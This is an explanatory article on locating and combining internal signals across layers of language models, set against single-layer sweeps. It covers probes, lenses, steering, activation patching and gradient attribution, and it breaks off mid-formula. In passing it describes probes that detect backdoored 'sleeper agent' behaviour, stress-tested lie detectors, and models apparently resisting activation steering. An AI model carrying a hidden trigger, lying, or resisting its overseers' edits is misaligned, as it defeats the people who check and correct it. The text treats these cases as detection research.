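# Locating internal signals across several layers to read and edit language models, compared with sweeping layer by layer

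## What it means to read and edit a model's internal signals

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It makes this prediction through a stack of layers, a few dozen in many models, and at every layer it holds long lists of numbers that represent what it has computed so far. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how such networks arrive at their outputs, read these numbers to find out what the model represents partway through a computation and edit them to change what it does next.

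Reading and editing a model's internal signals both require choosing which layers to use. The obvious approach is to try every layer and keep whichever works best. The alternative is to first identify the layers that matter, often several at different depths, and combine their signals before reading or editing. This takes more work up front, which raises the question of whether the results are more reliable.

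### One prompt, from bottom to top

The correct way to complete the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" is with "Austin". The prompt never mentions Texas, so a model must either infer the state or have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this prompt to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) then traced the prompt through every layer of Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, so we can follow the computation by layer number.

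The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. In Gemma-3-4B-it, each vector has 2,560 entries and passes through 34 layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector. This changing vector is called the token's residual stream. An activation is the vector that a component of the model outputs for one token at one layer. The activations that matter most here are the values of the residual stream after each layer.

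A layer contains two blocks. Attention moves information between tokens: for each token it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, and adds to the token's vector a mixture of what those tokens hold, in proportion to the weights. Information therefore travels only forwards through the text. Nothing at "Dallas" can depend on the word "is" that follows. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), handles one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the result through a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix, and much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen there. Leaving out some rescaling steps, if h is a token's vector as it enters the layer, then

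h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. (Attention also takes in the vectors of the earlier tokens.) Since both steps are additions, the residual stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the output of every block below. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this as the property that makes the architecture open to analysis, because it splits a computation into contributions from separate components.

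After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by a fixed unembedding matrix U to get one score for each word in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities. For the Dallas prompt, Gemma gives Austin a probability of 92%.

### Reading

The simplest reading tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from an activation. It is usually linear, which means it multiplies the activation h by a learned matrix and adds a constant to get its prediction. Barez and colleagues describe how, in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues looked for "sleeper agent" behaviour, where a model acts normally until a trigger appears in its input. They took the difference between activations for a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous, and scored new inputs by how far their activations lay along that direction. The score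 separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly (an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance). A probe is easy to build, but it needs suitable examples and predicts only the property it was built for.

A lens needs no such question. It maps an activation to scores over the model's whole vocabulary, so the reading is a ranked list of words. The logit lens applies U to a middle layer's vector as though the model had stopped there, which assumes that middle layers use the same format as the last one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which does not make that assumption, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they estimated a matrix J that describes how a small change at that layer affects the final layer at the same token and all later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. The scores are then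 U·J·h, again leaving out rescaling, and the top words are those that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Across 25 prompts about American cities, Zahedi and colleagues found the state among the Jacobian lens's top five words at the city token from about layer 7, while the logit lens did not show it until layer 22.

An activation decoder is a language model trained to describe another model's activations, or answer questions about them, in sentences. In one training example that Barez and colleagues reproduce, a prompt tells the target model to give its next reply a tone of triumphant hubris. The decoder receives an activation from the end of that prompt, along with a question about how the assistant will write its responses, and should answer that they will convey self-assured victory. Although these answers are easy to read, they are hard to trust because a decoder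 can reconstruct the original prompt from the activation and reason from that.

Probes, lenses and decoders share a more basic limit. They show what information someone can recover from an activation, but not whether the model uses it, which has to be tested by editing the activation.

### Editing

Steering means adding a vector to activations while the model runs, with its weights unchanged:

h ← h + αv

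Here v is a direction in the space of activations and α sets how far to push along it. The common recipe for v is a difference of means. Collect examples that show the behaviour you want and matching examples that show its opposite, run them all through the model, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(h over wanted examples) − mean(h over unwanted examples)

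Averaging tends to cancel random variation between examples, leaving what differs consistently between the two sets. Barez and colleagues describe a medical assistant that advises a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then backs down when the patient says it was probably stress. To make the assistant firmer, one writes pairs of statements, where the speaker stands by an assessment in one and drops it to please the user in the other, and computes v from the activations at the last token of each statement. Adding v at every step of generation pushes the model towards standing by its assessment.

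The recipe assumes that the behaviour corresponds to a direction in activation space. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that if v also overlaps with the directions for other concepts or behaviours, editing along v will change those too.

For the Dallas prompt, Zahedi and colleagues used a variant that computes the added vector afresh from each activation. Let o and n be unit-length directions for an old word and a new one. Their swap is

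h ← h − (h·o)o + s|h·o|n

The dot product h·o measures how much of the old word the activation contains. The edit removes that amount and adds s times as much of the new word. Replacing Texas with California at the "Dallas" token, at layer 21 with s = 4, changed Gemma's answer from Austin to Sacramento, which had a probability of 89%.

Weight editing instead changes the model's parameters, so the change is permanent and applies to every later prompt. ROME, a method from 2022, adds a small correction to the second matrix of a single MLP block to replace one fact with another. Zhang and colleagues describe the general problem as a trade-off between meeting the target and disturbing everything else as little as possible, with changes allowed only inside a part of the model chosen in advance.

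### Why depth matters

In the Gemma trace, the Jacobian lens ranks "Texas" among its top five words at the token "Dallas" from layer 6. At the last token, "is", "Texas" enters the top five only at layer 23, and "Austin" at layer 26. The top word there is "Illinois" at layer 23, "Washington" at 24, "Texas" at 25, then "Dallas" for several layers, and "Austin" from layer 31. Reading only the top word at the last token would therefore show "Texas" at just one of the 34 layers.

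The effect of an edit depends just as much on depth. Zahedi and colleagues ran the same question about Oakland and copied single activations from that run into the Dallas run (activation patching). Copying the city token's activation changed the answer at any layer up to 24 and had no effect from layer 25. Copying the last token's activation changed the answer only from layer 25 onward. So the information that decides the answer moves from the city token to the last token around layer 25.

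Texas can be read at both tokens, but editing it reliably gives the intended answer only at the city token. Across 40 pairs of American cities, swapping the state at that token at layer 21 produced the new state's capital 92% of the time. At the last token, the same swap worked at most 8% of the time at any layer, and on the Dallas prompt it made the model name California itself. The Texas signal at "Dallas" can be called a critical signal, an activation whose change alters the behaviour under study, while the one at "is" only accompanies the answer.

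These figures come from one small model and one wording of the question, but other models show a similar pattern. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) reports a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B, using cities, countries and capitals. Replacing the whole activation at the city token changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82–84% of prompts at layers 4 to 12, in 58% at layer 20 and in none at layer 24. The same replacement at the last token had almost no effect through layer 20 but always changed the answer at layer 24. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that when a group of "Texas" neurons is suppressed in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model still names state capitals, but of other states. Lindsey and colleagues made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" by suppressing its Texas features and activating the California ones.

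Lindsey and colleagues also found a memorised shortcut running alongside the two-step route. When Gemma was given prompts about cities outside the United States, the capital was usually readable as early as the country, as we would expect if it used a shortcut. If a model doesn't form an intermediate idea, we can't find one at any layer.

Jacobian lens readings also follow a coarser pattern across layers, whatever the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues describe them as noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model, and as showing little more than the upcoming word in the last few layers. The interesting content is in between, in a band that is still many layers wide.

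### Sweeping and localising

A layer sweep repeats the same reading or edit at every candidate layer and keeps the layer that scores best. Much of the literature uses this method by default. For example, Arditi and colleagues (2024) looked for a vector to control whether a chat model refuses a request by computing candidates at many layers and several token positions, then picking the one that performed best. A sweep requires no theory of how the model works, but each additional layer requires more computation.

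Localisation first scores layers or components to find the few that carry or control the signal. Its multi-layer form then unifies the signals from several of these places before reading or editing. One reason to keep several places is redundancy. Barez and colleagues point out that transformers, the type of network described above, can hold the same information in many components at once, so a component with a strong effect may still be a small part of the mechanism.

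The unifying step is needed because vectors from different layers have the same number of entries, but the same entry can mean different things at different layers. For each of 203 words, Zahedi and colleagues compared the direction that scores the word at the output with the direction that, at a given layer, later layers tend to turn into that word. The two were nearly perpendicular at layer 8, with a cosine of 0.06 (1 would mean identical directions), and the cosine rose to 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. Averaging a layer-8 vector with a layer-33 vector would therefore combine entries that mean different things. A shared representation avoids this by mapping activations from all the chosen layers into one set of coordinates, features or decoder inputs.

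### What counts as a good edit

Suppose someone edits a model's weights so that it gives Houston as the capital of Texas. Fact-editing studies have settled on a few measures for judging such an edit, and *MetaKE* (2026) gives their usual definitions. Efficacy is success on the edited prompt, so "The capital of Texas is" should now yield Houston. Generalisation is success on rephrasings, such as a question about where the Texas government sits. Specificity is the absence of change elsewhere, so California's capital should still be Sacramento. Studies often add fluency, because a damaged model tends to repeat itself. They estimate it from how varied the word sequences in the generated text are.

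How strictly these measures are scored matters a good deal. On CounterFact, a standard test set of false facts to insert, the usual protocol checks only that the new answer has become more probable than the old one (*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, 2026). A model that gives Houston 5% and Austin 4% passes, even if it would write a third word. *SUIT* (2025) argues for requiring the exact answer in the generated text, since an edited fact is of no use until it appears there. None of the four measures covers the Dallas prompt, which a consistent model should complete with Houston after the edit, because the prompt is neither a rephrasing of the edited sentence nor unrelated to it.

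Steering usually targets a tendency, such as giving in to users, so success is a matter of degree. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) weighs success on the target against side effects on language quality, on the model's other abilities and on its safety. Success and side effects both generally grew with the strength of the intervention, and on the two models tested no activation steering method beat a plain written instruction in the prompt on that trade-off. Because a method can raise its success rate just by intervening more strongly, ways of choosing layers should be compared at the same level of side effects, and any advantage should hold across inputs, rephrasings and repeated training runs.

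## What a layer-by-layer sweep costs and what it misses

A sweep for steering has three steps, each using separate examples. The first is to calculate a steering vector at every candidate layer from a training set, which takes little compute because a single pass through the model produces the activations of all its layers. The second is to add each vector at its own layer, at several strengths, and measure the model's behaviour on a validation set. The third is to evaluate the best-scoring layer and strength on a test set and report that score.

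Nearly all the work is in the second step. An edit changes everything the model computes above it, so each combination of layer and strength needs a fresh run, and N layers at m strengths take N × m runs. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried layers 10 to 31 at five strengths, which took 22 × 5 = 110 runs. They repeated this for five behaviours on three models, for a total of 1,650 runs. The work per run depends on the test. 110 runs produce 5,500 one-letter answers with 50 multiple-choice questions, or 3,520 full responses with 32 open-ended prompts, and a person or another model has to judge each full response.

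Trying the layers at one strength, and then the strengths at the best layer, would take at most 22 + 5 = 27 runs. But the best layer can depend on the strength. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) edited Llama-3-8B to supply a missing fact. The edit worked best in the last layer at normal strength, but in a middle layer at four times that strength.

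Steering several layers together multiplies the options much faster. The number of ways to choose three layers from 22 is

(22 × 21 × 20) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1,540

and from 32 it is 4,960. Five strengths turn the 1,540 sets into 7,700 runs if the three layers share a strength, and into 192,500 if each has its own. Going from three layers to four, out of 32, raises the number of sets from 4,960 to 35,960. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, searched every three-layer set on two models with 8 billion parameters and considered anything larger infeasible.

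### The cost of reading every layer

Sweeping with probes takes much less compute, because the model runs only once per example and the stored activations can be used to fit a probe at each layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) covers all 32 layers of a model this way, with a probe built from a difference of means.

Lenses can require far more parameters, although the logit lens adds none because it reuses the model's own unembedding matrix. Before applying that matrix, a trained lens multiplies the activation by a learned d × d matrix and adds a learned vector of length d, where d is the model's width, the number of entries in an activation. This takes d² + d parameters for each point read in the model. With p reading points in each of L layers, the total is about pLd². The model's own size also grows in proportion to depth and the square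 of width, with roughly 12d² parameters per layer in the standard design. Six trained lenses per layer therefore have about half as many parameters as the model, whatever its size.

Llama-3.3-70B has a width of 8,192 and 80 layers. Six reading points per layer and two extra ones make 482, so the full set of lenses has

482 × (8,192² + 8,192) ≈ 32.35 billion parameters.

Training takes 12 bytes of memory for each parameter, to hold its value, its gradient and two running averages. That makes 388 GB, nearly ten times what one of the 40 GB processors in the study could hold. The remedy that Pettyjohn and colleagues use is to build each matrix from the identity matrix plus the product of a d × r matrix and an r × d matrix, with r much smaller than d. Each lens then has 2dr + d parameters, and at r = 64 the set has

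482 × (2 × 8,192 × 64 + 8,192) ≈ 0.51 billion parameters,

which take up 6.1 GB. The saving has a price in the early layers. On the small model GPT-2, the cheap lens and the full one agreed on the top word 89% of the time at the last layer but only 57% at the first.

The Jacobian lens needs no training, but estimating its matrices takes about one backward pass (a calculation of how each activation affects a later one) per activation entry, per prompt, according to *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026). For a model as wide as Gemma-3-4B-it, with 2,560 entries per activation, a thousand prompts would take about 2.56 million backward passes. The same passes serve every layer, and afterwards each reading takes a single matrix multiplication. But each new version of the model needs a new fit, which is a burden for anyone following a model through training.

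Training many separate lenses can also take much longer than training fewer shared ones with the same total number of parameters. *Counting Circuits* (2026) compares 784 separately trained lenses for attention heads with 28 lenses that the heads share. Each set has about 360 million parameters. The separate lenses took about 40 minutes to train and the shared ones less than one minute, mostly because each separate lens repeats the same training overhead.

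### What single-layer results leave out

Even when there is enough compute for a sweep, it tests each layer alone and so misses some signals. Suppose two components at different depths can each supply the state for the Dallas prompt. Disabling either one leaves the answer unchanged, so a sweep would record no effect at either depth. Only disabling them together would reveal that they matter.

Reading has a similar problem. If five layers each gave a correct reading 70% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote among them would be correct 84% of the time. A sweep would still measure 70%. The gain from combining real layers should be smaller, because the residual stream carries much of the same vector to later layers, so the layers are far from independent.

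A sweep also picks a single layer to use for all inputs. If an edit works best at layer 12 for half the inputs and at layer 20 for the other half, layer 16 may work best on average even though it isn't the best layer for any input. Nelwan and Wicaksono found that the best layers did change from one input to the next.

In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) ran a small sweep to choose a layer for a writing tool whose sliders steer the style of Qwen3.5-4B, for example by making a draft more formal or more vivid. They tried six layers (12, 16, 18, 21, 24 and 25) on four prompts. For each layer and prompt, they extracted the three main directions along which the model's sampled drafts varied, which gave 72 configurations. For each configuration, they generated two texts, steered in opposite directions, and another model judged whether the texts differed as intended and whether both stayed fluent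 and on task.

No layer was best for every prompt and direction. Layers 18 to 24 gave the most consistent results, and Mallavarapu and Gu chose layer 21 as a midpoint. That is a sensible way to set up a tool but weak evidence about where style is located in the model. They extracted new directions at each layer, so the sweep did not compare the same edit across layers, and they varied the strength only in a separate test.

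Single-layer results also don't show how two edits combine. Nelwan and Wicaksono found that the steering vectors in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.65 and up to 0.92 between neighbouring layers. Adding a neighbouring layer therefore mostly repeats the first edit. In about a third of cases, the best set of three layers included one at the very bottom of the model that did almost nothing. When the third layer was an active one in the middle, it added 8 percentage points to the probability of the target answer.

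Their results also suggest that interactions between layers are less of an obstacle than the 4,960 sets imply. Testing the 32 layers one at a time and using the best three together recovered 93–100% of the gain from the exhaustive search on Llama, depending on the behaviour, and 68–98% on the other model, Aya-Expanse-8B. Both methods chose layers for each input by checking against the correct answer (oracle selection), so neither could be used in practice.

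### Why the winning score is too high

The best score in a sweep is partly luck. Each layer's measured score is its true score plus error from the limited number of test questions, and picking the highest score favours layers with positive errors. Suppose 22 layers all have a true accuracy of 70% and we test each on 50 questions. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points. The largest of 22 independent errors averages 1.9 standard errors above zero, so the best-scoring layer would appear to be about 82% accurate. A real sweep tests the layers on the same questions, and the layers share much of their content, so their errors tend to be correlated and the inflation is smaller.

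This is why the validation set has to be separate from the test set. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured what happens without that separation, in models trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. If T(s) is the test score at layer s, and v is the layer with the best validation score, their penalty is

π = max T(s) − T(v)

Choosing the layer on test scores raised the result by an average of 0.034 over 36 comparisons, and by 0.191 in the worst one, where the maximum score is 1. In 9 of the 36, it reversed the conclusion about whether an inner layer was better than the output layer. Not all of this increase, π, is bias, because a small validation set is also noisy and can lead to choosing a layer that really is worse.

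The effect looks smaller for probes on language models. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports that the peak score differs from the score at a layer chosen on held-out data by only 0.001 to 0.019 per task. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the top three layers of each model differ by less than 0.015, so the choice among them hardly matters.

When several layers perform almost equally well, a sweep can produce a reliable probe without reliably identifying the best layer. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained probes to predict whether code that Qwen3-4B had yet to write would pass its tests. Di Cicco split the data at random 50 times and chose the layer using only the training part of each split. The probes did well, with an average AUROC of 0.881. But the chosen layer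 varied, with layer 30 chosen in only 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8, because all eight layers tried were nearly tied. Those eight were the last of the model's 36 layers, and most of the choices fell at the early end of that range, so layers before it might have done just as well.

Separate validation data helps only if it resembles the data the probe will be used on. For two lie-detecting probes on Llama 3.3 70B, validation pointed to layers 4 and 5, unusually early for an 80-layer model. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) instead uses layers 22 and 36 for its main results. Neither choice was better on every evaluation. Moving the first probe from layer 4 to layer 22 raised its AUROC from 0.645 to 0.862 on one evaluation and lowered it from 0.520 to 0.170 on another.

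### A robot policy for every layer

An unusually complete sweep comes from robotics. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Many designs keep an existing vision-language model unchanged and train a second network, the action head, to turn that model's activations into movements. The designer must choose which layers the action head reads.

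Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Layer Mystery of VLA*, trained a separate action head for every layer of three vision-language-action models, on two sets of simulated tasks (LIBERO and CALVIN), with three random seeds each. The models have 92 layers in total (28, 28 and 36), so the sweep required 552 trained policies. Each combination of model and task set took between 94 and 152 hours on an H100 processor, about 756 hours in total.

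They then compared the best single layer with nine designs that fuse several layers. The designs pair three ways of fusing with three ways of choosing layers: evenly spaced, deepest, or those that had done best individually. The last column below gives the range of the nine designs' results, in percentage points relative to the best single layer.

| Model and task set | Best layer | Success at best layer | Success at deepest layer | Fused designs against best layer |
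|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B, LIBERO | 15 of 28 | 76.3% | 62.9% | −20.2 to −1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, LIBERO | 3 of 28 | 76.8% | 55.6% | −26.7 to −4.1 |
| ABot-Pretrain-4B, LIBERO | 31 of 36 | 98.4% | 96.6% | −53.0 to +0.2 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B, CALVIN | 11 of 28 | 64.4% | 39.6% | −27.2 to +2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, CALVIN | 16 of 28 | 64.7% | 36.0% | −26.1 to +0.6 |
| ABot-Pretrain-4B, CALVIN | 12 of 36 | 66.1% | 48.8% | −23.5 to +20.7 |

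The best single layer changed from 3 to 16 in Qwen and from 31 to 12 in ABot between the two task sets, so a sweep on one set would have been a poor guide to the other. Fusing layers rarely helped, and 47 of the 54 fused designs did worse than the best single layer. Five of the seven exceptions used the same fusion method, APT, which also changes the structure of the action head. When Liu and colleagues gave that action head several copies of one layer instead of several different layers, the best result was higher than with any of the three fused sets, so APT's advantage seems to come from the action head rather than the fusion.

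However, the comparison favours single layers. Liu and colleagues used the same runs to choose the best layer and to report its success rate, so they describe that rate as an in-sample figure. The fused designs weren't selected from 28 or 36 candidates in this way. Success at the best layer varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 5.3 points, so luck could account for a few points of the gap. On LIBERO, fusing the individually best layers fell short of the best single layer by 0.1 to 5.4 points, which may be mostly due to this selection effect, but the effect can't explain gaps of 20 points or more.

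The best single layer is also a demanding standard, since finding it requires the whole sweep. Fusing evenly spaced layers requires no sweep, and it outperformed reading the deepest layer in 15 of 18 cases. A fixed middle layer would have been a stronger comparison than the deepest layer. Layer 16 came within 3.3 points of the best layer on average, although Liu and colleagues identified it only after seeing all the results.

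They also offer a theoretical reason to expect little from fusion. Each layer's output is a fixed function of the output below it, so the shallowest layer in a set already determines all the others. If Z is the combined output of the set, Z₁ is the output of its shallowest layer and A is the correct action, then

I(Z; A) = I(Z₁; A)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The argument applies when the reader sees the activations of every token, as these action heads do. It doesn't apply to a single token, because attention brings in information from other tokens along the way, as it brings "Texas" to the end of the Dallas prompt. It also ignores how easy the information is to extract. In 28 of the 54 cases, the fused design did better than the shallowest layer in its set, which would be surprising if the amount of information were all that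 mattered.

### When a sweep is the better choice

A sweep is simple to run and measures the outcome of interest directly, whereas a method that predicts good layers from some other quantity can pick the wrong ones. For probes on stored activations, there is little reason to use another method. The same is true for steering a small model when the answers are short and easy to score, as with the 5,500 one-letter answers above. The case for sweeping weakens as the model grows, as each output takes more work to judge, or when more than two or three layers are to be edited together.

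Testing a layer-selection method that uses less compute also requires a sweep. Liu and colleagues tested one that trains a small network to match a given action to the right one of 512 inputs, then selects the layer whose activations make this easiest. It took 5 to 14 processor-hours per combination of model and task set. The layers it selected fell 3.7 points short of the best on average and 8.8 points at worst, compared with an average of 17.9 points for always reading the deepest layer. Measuring those shortfalls required the 552 trained policies.

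## Locating the layers and components that matter

Methods for scoring layers and components differ widely in how much computation they need. Activation patching needs one run of the model per location. Gradient methods estimate the result of every patch from three passes through the model. Statistics such as the discriminability index need no extra runs, because they reuse the activations used to compute the steering vector.

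### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect and have different answers. For example, the clean prompt can be the Dallas prompt, and the corrupted prompt can be the same sentence about Oakland. We run the model on both, store the activations, and choose a score S for the answer, such as the model's output score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento". We then run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and token with the clean one. The layers above recompute from the restored activation, and the change in S is the effect of that location.

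For example, suppose S is 5 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. If restoring the city token's activation at layer 15 raises S to 3.2, the effect is 3.2 − (−4) = 7.2, or 80% of the gap of 9 between the two runs. If restoring the last token's activation at the same layer raises S only to −3.8, the effect is about 2% of the gap. Repeating this for every token and layer shows which tokens carry the information that decides the answer at each layer.

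The Gemma experiment with these two cities copied activations in the opposite direction, from the Oakland run into the Dallas run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, call that direction noising and the restoring direction denoising. Denoising tests whether an activation is enough to bring the answer back, and noising tests whether the answer depends on it. The two tests can give different results. If either of two components can supply "Texas", noising each one alone gives both a score of zero, for the same reason a single-layer sweep would miss them. Restoring one of them in the corrupted run brings "Austin" back, so denoising gives both a high score. If the answer needs both components, the results are reversed.

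The choice of corrupted prompt also limits what patching can find. The Dallas and Oakland prompts both ask for a capital, so a component that represents the request for a capital has nearly the same activation in both runs. Swapping that activation has little effect, even though the answer depends on the component. Finding the component would require a different pair of prompts, such as one that asks for the capital and another that asks for the governor.

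With 32 layers and 20 tokens, there are 640 locations and therefore 640 patched runs for one pair of prompts. Activation patching is therefore also a sweep, over tokens as well as layers, that scores each location by its effect on one answer. Each run is short because it needs only the output scores at the last token, and nobody has to judge a generated response. But the compute required grows with the number of prompts times the number of components, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out, so a hundred pairs would take 64,000 runs. Patching every individual neuron (a single entry of the vector inside an MLP) becomes impractical. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a model from Google DeepMind.

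Patching locations in groups can save runs without approximating the model. Patching the 640 locations in 32 blocks of 20 takes 32 runs, and searching inside a block takes 20 more. If two blocks have large effects, the total is 72 runs. This assumes that effects roughly add up, and a block with a large positive and a large negative effect could look unimportant. Kramár and colleagues recommend blocks for a single pair of prompts and random subsets for many pairs, comparing the average effect of the subsets that include a component with the average of those that don't.

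Averaging over many pairs can hide some components that respond to only one name or object in the test set. Their average effect is small, even though they determine the answer for prompts containing that name or object.

### Compensation by later layers

A patch changes what every later layer receives, and later layers may offset the change. Suppose an attention head (one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention block) adds 3 to the score for "Austin", and a later head adds 2 more than usual when the first head's output is missing. Removing the first head has a direct effect of −3, through its own contribution to the final vector, and an indirect effect of +2, through the later head, so the score falls by only 1. Activation patching measures this total, so it would rank the first head below one that adds 1.5 and has no backup.

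Kramár and colleagues note that total and direct effects often differ significantly for this reason. Direct effects are easy to calculate for every component at once, because the final vector is a sum of contributions. But they can't replace patching, because the model computes its answer from the last token's vector, so a component at an earlier token has no direct effect. The "Texas" signal at the city token, which controls the answer in Gemma, would score zero.

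Path patching, an intermediate option, changes an activation only along a chosen route through the model and keeps everything else at its original value. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that this makes it possible to measure how components affect one another. In the example above, a researcher could remove the first head's contribution while holding the later head fixed, and recover the full effect of −3. Path patching requires many more tests, since a model has far more routes than components.

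Steering may run into the same problem. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80 gave clearer cases of resistance to the edit than steering at layer 50. In Gemma-2-27B, resistance was more common at layer 22 than at layer 34. The study chose these layers partly because they showed the resistance best. The proposed explanation, still a hypothesis, is that an edit at an earlier layer leaves more layers to process and correct it. If this is right, an early layer could carry a signal clearly and still be a poor place to add one.

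### Estimating patches with gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch without running it. The gradient of S with respect to an activation h lists how much S changes per unit of change in each entry of h. Multiplying it by the actual difference between the two runs gives

effect ≈ (h_clean − h_corrupted) · ∂S/∂h

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. (For noising, the gradient comes from the clean run and the difference is reversed.) Suppose an activation has just two entries, with values (1, 2) in the corrupted run and (3, 1) in the clean run, and the gradient is (1.5, −0.5). The estimated effect is 2 × 1.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 3.5.

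One backward pass produces the gradients for all activations, so the whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Because a backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, the total for 32 layers and 20 tokens is equivalent to about four forward passes instead of 640. The same passes also cover every attention head and neuron.

The estimate can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares estimated with exact effects for the connections between components. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. For the connection with the largest estimate, the effect rose steeply at first and then levelled off as the activation moved towards its value in the other run, so the slope at the starting point exaggerated the effect.

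Such errors do less harm when researchers use the estimates only to decide which locations to patch first. Kramár and colleagues rank all components by estimated effect, then patch them in that order. Patching reveals any overestimate, but a component whose effect is underestimated may rank too low to be patched. Their method, AtP\*, therefore corrects two causes of underestimates.

The first cause is saturation. An attention block computes its weights by comparing one token's query vector with other tokens' key vectors and passing the scores through a softmax. When only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. If the attention score falls from 6 to −2, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a change of −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, more than 40 times too small. AtP\* recalculates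 the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer that produces the offsetting effect, the estimate is 5. In a 32-layer model, the average would be about 0.21, which moves the component up the ranking.

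These repeats make AtP\* use much more compute than plain attribution patching. For 32 layers, it needs the equivalent of roughly 70 forward passes, about a ninth of the 640 runs that exact patching needs. The reduction becomes very large only with smaller components such as neurons, because AtP\* needs the same 70 passes for a million of them.

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the forward passes needed to find and verify the components with the largest effects. Attribution patching beat every alternative, including patching in groups, and was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. For attention, most of the further improvement came from recalculating the attention weights. Blocking layers one at a time recovered a few important neurons, two of which had direct effects 5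 and 12 times as large as their total effects. It helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to one pair of prompts. To check what the ranking has missed, they suggest patching random subsets of the components outside the top 1,024, which puts an upper limit on the largest effect left among them.

Another correction, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two runs. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* uses a version of this method because it is more accurate than a single gradient. In the attention example, averaging the gradient at five evenly spaced points between 6 and −2 gives an estimated change of −0.89, close to the true −0.88.

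Gradients are still not a good way to choose a whole layer, because replacing the entire residual stream at a token is a large change, and a straight-line estimate is less reliable for large changes. Kramár and colleagues did not test this case, but they suggest exact patching for layers and for windows of several layers. With short prompts, 640 runs are feasible anyway. Gradients are more useful for finding heads, neurons or features inside the layers that exact patching picks out, although some weight-editing methods also use gradients to choose layers.

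How strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to whether it is critical. A feature here is one entry in the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many features can be active on a prompt, and people often edit the most active ones. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead ranked features by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates the effect of setting the feature to zero. They tested both rankings at layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B Instruct, on reading-comprehension questions that the model answered correctly. Removing the ten most active features left 92% of the answers exactly right, while removing the ten with the highest gradient scores left 51%.

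The same features were much less useful for producing a chosen answer. Shu and colleagues replaced the top ten features for one question with the top ten for another question about the same passage. The model gave the second question's answer in 8% of cases, compared with 4.6% when they selected features by activation alone.

### Statistics of activations already collected

Patching and its gradient estimates need an answer to score, but many steering targets, such as giving in to users, are tendencies that show up across a whole response. A steering study always has two sets of activations, one from examples that show the behaviour and one from examples that don't. How well the sets separate at a layer can serve as that layer's score.

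The discriminability index d′ measures the separation along the steering direction. Project every activation onto the line through the two sets' means. If the projected means are μ₊ and μ₋ and the variances are σ₊² and σ₋², then

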